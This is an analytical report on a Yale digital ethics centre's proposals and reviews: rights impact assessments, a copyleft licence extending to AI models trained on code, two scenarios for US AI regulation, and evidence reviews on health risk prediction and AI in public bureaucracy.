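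The gap the paper identified remained after the Act passed. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but Mantelero (2025) wrote that work on this assessment was still under way and needed a more coherent framework. There is also little practice to learn from. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties for listed high-risk uses were not due until August 2026, and the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

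### A licence that follows code into a model

The centre's second proposal would work through private licences instead of public regulators. Programmers who publish open-source code keep their copyright and give everyone permission to use the code on certain conditions. *Permissive* licences require little more than credit. *Copyleft* licences also require people who distribute a modified version to share it on the same terms. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) distinguishes weak copyleft, which covers only the modified parts, from strong copyleft, which typically covers the whole work built on the code.

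Generative AI may offer a way around these terms. The title of a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, gives the example of a company that trains a model on copyleft code from an operating system's kernel, then releases the model under a permissive licence. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) describes how users got GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to reproduce copyrighted code word for word without its licence, and how a lawsuit followed. But such copying seems to be uncommon. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT returned code that might breach a copyleft licence in at most 3.35% of cases, though supplying more of the surrounding code made close matches more likely. Programmers who could object only to copied output would therefore rarely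 have grounds to do so.

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contextual Copyleft AI licence, which extends the duties attached to training code to any generative model trained on it. Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development* explains that the licence treats the model as a derivative work, like a modified version of a program. A company that trained a model on the code would then have to make the model open too. This would make it harder for companies to market closed models as open, a practice known as openwashing.

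According to Open Source For You's *Yale Researchers Propose Open Source Rules For Generative AI*, the developer would have to disclose the model's architecture and training data. If that means the data themselves, the requirement is demanding. According to The Drop Times' *Open Source AI Debate Moves Toward Provenance and Reproducibility*, the existing Open Source AI Definition requires only information about the data, along with code and model parameters. A developer may also have no right to republish other people's data, a problem that *Legal Aspects for Software Developers* had already raised about strong copyleft.

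The main obstacle is that a company can ignore copyleft terms if the law already allows it to train on the code without a licence. In the United States this depends on *fair use*, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the main rulings. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge found the training transformative but thought that authors might well win if they proved that AI-generated substitutes were harming their market. A third court rejected fair use for a legal search tool that doesn't generate text, and that case is on appeal.

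None of these cases was about open-source code, but they suggest that the licence would be hard to enforce. Anthropic had to pay because of the piracy claim, and a company that downloads code from a public repository hasn't pirated it. Market harm is also harder to prove when developers give their code away. The developers could argue that the licence is a contract as well as a copyright permission, but a contract binds only people who accept it, and many people who receive copies of the code may not have done so.

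The licence may have better prospects in Europe. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to mine works that they can lawfully access, unless the owner opts out. A programmer who opted out could then allow mining under the contextual licence. But Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) found that public-interest developers already spend scarce money and computing power on handling opt-outs that follow no common standard. Another special licence would add to the work of these developers, who are the most willing to release their models. The centre has an interest in their success, since Floridi and his co-authors argue in *Open-Source AI Made in the EU*, which the centre announced in May 2025, that Europe should develop its own open-source foundation models.

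Even a fully enforceable licence would help only if enough programmers adopted it. A company that wants to keep its model closed can avoid code under the new licence and train on the plentiful permissively licensed code instead. The plan would put pressure on AI companies only once projects they can't do without had switched, and a project with hundreds of contributors may need the consent of most of them to switch.

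Shanklin and colleagues published the proposal in a peer-reviewed law journal in 2026. In the 2025 version, they had acknowledged that open models are easier to misuse directly and called the licence viable only within a "robust regulatory environment". It was far from clear in 2025 who would provide such an environment for American developers.

### Two futures for American regulation

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he issued a new order requiring advisers to look for actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). Novelli, Akriti Gaur and Floridi responded in April with *Two Futures of AI Regulation under the Trump Administration*.

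In the first future, the federal government does little and the states write the rules. In the second, Congress passes a law that overrides state laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*. The article weighs each path's constitutional problems and its effects on innovation and state autonomy. It also argues that some targeted federal intervention may remain necessary even under a president who wants less regulation.

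Neither path made much progress in 2025. Nearly every state considered AI legislation, but only about 9% of the bills tracked in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) became law, and most of those dealt with government use of AI or state investment rather than placing direct duties on companies. Pre-emption also stalled when the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot by itself override a state law.

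An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result.

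The article was right that a deregulating administration might still intervene. But the two scenarios it described differed in whether states or Congress would make the law, and in 2026 the executive used powers it already had. Carnegie Endowment (2024) had come closer on the subject matter. It identified common ground between Trump and Biden on AI leadership, security and competition with China, and predicted that companies would keep testing unreleased systems for security reasons. A legal analysis can list a government's available powers, but which one an administration will use depends largely on politics.

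*The Impact of Modern Big Tech Antitrust on Digital Sovereignty* (2025), by Hine, David Wong and Floridi, traces how US antitrust enforcers' attitudes towards large technology companies have changed and compares the American approach to competition law with others.

### The meeting with state lawmakers

In spring 2025 the centre also held a conference for state lawmakers and AI experts on how to balance innovation and regulation. The announcement cited more than 700 AI bills introduced in 2024 and the lack of a federal framework, but named no participants or particular bills.

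No known bill or official document credits the meeting. Legislators in Connecticut, the centre's home state, again ended their session without regulating AI for businesses, as CT Mirror (2025) reported. This is weak evidence about the conference's influence, because the conference probably came too late in the session to change much. Government Technology's *Yale Students Advise Connecticut Governor on State AI Policy* describes a separate project, in which students worked with the Yale researchers Sonnenfeld and Henriques, so it isn't evidence of the centre's influence either.

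A bill that borrows the centre's wording would be better evidence of influence, as would a sponsor saying that the meeting changed a draft. When the centre opened, Floridi said it could influence legislation, but there is so far no public sign that it has done so at the state level.

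## Reviews of evidence on AI in health care and public services

To find out whether AI tools help anyone, the centre mostly reviews other people's studies instead of running its own. It has used two kinds of review. In a *systematic review*, researchers gather and appraise all the published research on a question, using a stated search method. A *scoping review* maps the published research on a topic, usually without grading its quality.

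### Predicting who will need care

Health services in many countries use software to identify patients who are likely to need a lot of care, such as an emergency stay in hospital. A family doctor's surgery runs the software on its records and offers high-risk patients extra help, perhaps a medication review or a visit from a nurse, in the hope of preventing a crisis.

*Promising algorithms to perilous applications*, a June 2024 review by Oddy, Zhang and colleagues, compared this hope with the evidence. Jessica Morley, the centre's health researcher, was the third of the four authors. They looked for studies that developed, checked or deployed such models among "unselected" patients, meaning a surgery's general population rather than only people with a particular disease. They screened 3,897 articles and kept 51 studies, which covered 28 models. The Yale Digital Ethics Center called all 28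 "AI models" when it announced that the journal had put the review in its top ten for 2024. The review's term, "risk prediction models", is safer because many older tools of this kind are simple statistical formulas.

The review assessed accuracy by *discrimination*, which is how well a model ranks people who will need care above people who won't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will need care than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

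Researchers had tested half of the models on patients other than those used to build them, but only two in another country. The models' discrimination (how well they separated patients with the outcome from those without it) didn't depend on where the test took place, and Oddy and colleagues considered it satisfactory. But two models provide little evidence about whether a model built in one health system would work in another.

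The results in practice were much worse. In most of the real-world evaluations, the targeted patients used health services as much as before, or significantly more. Only a third of the reports showed some benefit. The authors concluded that the evidence didn't support tying more costly programmes to these predictions, and called for independent appraisal of the tools already in wide use.

### How a good prediction can help nobody

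Some published figures for a model of asthma attacks show how this can happen. According to *Development and validation of a machine learning risk prediction model for asthma*, the model had an AUC of 0.75. It caught 30% of the adults who went on to have an attack and correctly cleared 95% of those who didn't. Of the people it flagged, 36% had an attack. Together these figures imply roughly the following for 1,000 patients:

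| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 868 | 928 |
| Total | 86 | 914 | 1,000 |

The model has some predictive value, since a flagged patient is about four times as likely as the average patient to have an attack. But if the surgery invites all 72 flagged patients for a check-up that makes no difference, there will still be 86 attacks, and the surgery will have used 72 appointments. Even if a perfect model flagged exactly the 86 people who would have attacks, the same check-up would prevent none of the attacks.

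If the check-up instead prevents a quarter of attacks among the people who come, it prevents only six or seven of the 86 attacks, because most of the people who needed help were never on the list. The tool's benefit therefore depends at least as much on the treatment as on the prediction, and a study that reports only an AUC leaves the treatment out.

A family doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* wanted any new tool to come with an effective intervention that was easy to access and didn't add paperwork. Other health workers worried about alert fatigue, when staff see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them.

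The finding that patients used more care is harder to interpret, because the extra appointments count as use and a nurse who visits a frail patient may discover an illness that needs treatment. More admissions are a failure if the aim was to keep people out of hospital, but more care may be a success if the aim was to find untreated disease, and telling the two apart requires data on patients' health.

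Counting reports also has limits. A finding such as "one-third showed some benefit" gives a small local evaluation the same weight as a large trial and leaves out the size of the benefit. Weak study designs can also make a tool look more effective than it is. People who were in hospital three times last year will, on average, go less often this year with or without the software, so researchers who don't use a comparison group may wrongly credit the software with the improvement. Reviewers can point out such weaknesses, but they can't add the missing comparison group.

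The journal accepted the review in May 2024, so the review covers evidence only up to then. Later work on prediction has followed much the same pattern. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users* describes Norwegian models that kept their accuracy on data from a second population study and worked acceptably even with survey answers alone. It claims only "potential utility" for prevention. In *Predicting Healthcare Utilization Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence*, Gallego-Moll, Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues set out to map the field's data sets, methods and reporting standards, not to find out whether patients do better.

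The gap remained in September 2026, when PHG Foundation's *Risk prediction tools in primary care* (2026) reported that tools for predicting disease rarely reach patients and that nobody evaluates them when they do. THIS Institute's *Bringing modern risk-prediction tools into primary care* (2026) notes that such tools nevertheless feature in several national plans in England, and presents recommendations from expert workshops on the technical barriers to using them. Removing those barriers would get more predictions to doctors, but the asthma example suggests this won't help much unless doctors also have something effective to offer.

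### Officials who grant benefits and impose sanctions

The political scientist Michael Lipsky coined the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public servants who use their own judgement in handing out benefits and penalties. If a claimant misses an appointment at the job centre because her child is ill, the rules may allow a cut in her payments, but the official can accept the excuse. This freedom, called *discretion*, lets officials be humane but also arbitrary.

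Cara Gillingham, Morley and Floridi examined how AI affects these officials in *The Effects of AI on Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a scoping review that the Yale Digital Ethics Center announced in April 2025. Governments often promise that a human will make the final decision, but that promise means little if the software has already shaped the choice. For example, Britain's welfare department uses a model to score the fraud risk of requests for Universal Credit advances, and staff then decide whether to pay, according to Chichet's *AI in UK Public Services*. An official with a long queue may find it easier to go along with the model's warning than to explain why she ignored it.

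Some discretion also moves away from front-line staff, for example to whoever decides how high a fraud score must be to trigger a check. That decision affects every claimant at once. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that research has focused too narrowly on the front line, and that AI changes rule-based discretion throughout government. If they are right, interviews with front-line staff will miss part of the effect.

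The amount of discretion that automation could affect also varies between services. *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a systematic review comparing sectors, attributes the differences to how decisions were structured before automation. By that explanation, software should change little about a fixed parking fine, where the official already had few choices, but could change a great deal in child protection.

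*Research on digital discretion* (Johansson, 2025) covered 168 articles on how digital technologies of all kinds affect officials' autonomy. An earlier scoping review confined to AI, *Beyond theoretical speculations*, included only 22 of 4,277 articles and criticized the field for having many theories and little empirical evidence. Claims about AI in particular therefore rest on much less evidence than the count of 168 suggests.

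Scoping reviews, including the one by Gillingham and her co-authors, can show which effects researchers have reported and which services they have neglected, but not how common an effect is or whether decisions became fairer. To find that out, researchers would need to give similar cases to officials with and without the software and compare the results.

Some public-sector AI affects who gets help without influencing an official's decision. Pilots of GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, involved more than 10,000 people and 26,000 questions about matters such as tax, benefits and visas. Chichet reports that its accuracy rose from 76% in early tests to 90% in later ones. At 90%, one answer in ten is still wrong. Someone wrongly told that she isn't eligible may never apply, and studies of officials' discretion would not include her case.

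### Why health AI falls short, according to Morley and Floridi

The review of prediction tools found a shortfall but did not fully explain it. Morley and Floridi offer an explanation in *Closing the AI Benefits Gap*, an essay first posted in May 2025 and printed in Fondazione Giorgio Cini's *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2026). It came out of a three-day symposium that the Venetian foundation and the centre held in November 2024. Morley, Hine, Roberts and 22 colleagues give a longer version in *Global Health in the Age of AI* (2025).

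The essay starts from Floridi's thesis of agency without intelligence. AI could in theory bring specialist knowledge to places without specialists, but the essay argues that four obstacles hinder this in practice. Ethical principles are hard to apply and sometimes conflict, which makes hospitals hesitate. Patient records are often missing, outdated or locked inside a supplier's system, especially for groups that already get poor care. Patients and staff have little reason to trust AI while there is no agreement on what counts as good evidence that it works. Regulators lack the money and skills to keep up, so it is unclear who is liable when something goes wrong.

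Many organisations are working on one hurdle or another, but Morley and Floridi think that these separate efforts can't succeed without a common plan. Buying an electronic record system, for instance, doesn't by itself produce clean data. They propose five requirements for the whole system:

| Requirement | Example of a measure |
|---|---|
| Robust data exchange | Send the model to where the records are, so that the records needn't move |
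| Certainty and autonomy for staff and patients | Protect doctors' right to override AI advice |
| Actively protected values | Involve patients at every stage, and put neglected conditions first |
| Validated outcomes and accountability | Test doctor plus AI, and document development decisions |
| Environmental sustainability | Require an environmental impact assessment |

They argue that even all five would not be enough, because health AI has the wrong purpose. Policymakers and technology companies want it to predict and treat disease in individuals, when it could do more for whole populations. The essay gives three reasons for concern. Talk of "empowering" patients shifts responsibility for health onto them. Algorithms work worst where health needs are greatest, because the data there are poorest. And an app lets politicians avoid harder problems such as bad housing or low incomes. Morley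 made the same case to a British audience in Digital Health's *NHS ‘missing opportunity to leverage AI’ says Morley* (2025). *The Ethics of AI in Health Care* (Morley and Floridi, 2024) had already looked beyond the individual, sorting its material into six levels, from the individual to society.

The diagnosis of the prediction tools is plausible. But Morley and Floridi call risk algorithms "largely ineffective, and sometimes directly harmful" without citing the 2024 review, which would have been their best evidence that the algorithms are largely ineffective. The review doesn't establish that they are sometimes harmful, since greater use of health services isn't proof of harm.

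They also report that fewer than 2% of AI models get beyond the prototype stage. That is a poor record for developers, but it doesn't measure how well the remaining models perform. Most experimental drugs fail too, and patients still benefit from the ones that succeed. Sweden's MASAI trial, a strong counterexample to the general pessimism, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Results published in 2025 showed 29% more cancers detected with AI and 44% less reading work for radiologists. Detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, but the reduced workload is already a benefit. The trial fits the essay's observation that successes cluster in narrow fields and rich countries.

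Generative AI is a problem for the argument about hesitation. The Fondazione Giorgio Cini volume itself cites a survey in which 20% of British family doctors used it in routine practice. These doctors didn't wait for better records or clearer law. For chatbots, the more urgent worry may be that use is growing faster than the evidence. Morley acknowledged the difficulty in Hamm's *The AI Balancing Act* (2025), asking how anyone can "put bounds on something that can be easily used for many different things". Most reviews of health AI cover single-purpose tools, so their findings may not apply to generative AI.

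The Coalition for Health AI, an American industry and health-care group, also holds that a good model isn't enough. It reached this position by consensus in Bioethics Today's *Bridging the Gap*, which treats the model, its interface and the clinic's workflow as one system. Agreement among experts gives some support to this view of the problem, but it doesn't show that the proposed measures work. The essay describes the guidance developers already face as overwhelming, then lists 27 measures of its own without ranking them or estimating their cost, so a health ministry with money for three would not know which to choose. To find out, someone would have to introduce the measures in some hospitals before others and compare patient outcomes.

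The centre has no prominent study that runs an experiment or analyses newly collected data. It announced more than a dozen papers from December 2024 to July 2025 and described none of them that way. They are mostly conceptual and legal arguments, along with the two reviews. In February 2025, however, it advertised a postdoctoral post in social data science, a field whose researchers collect and analyse their own data.
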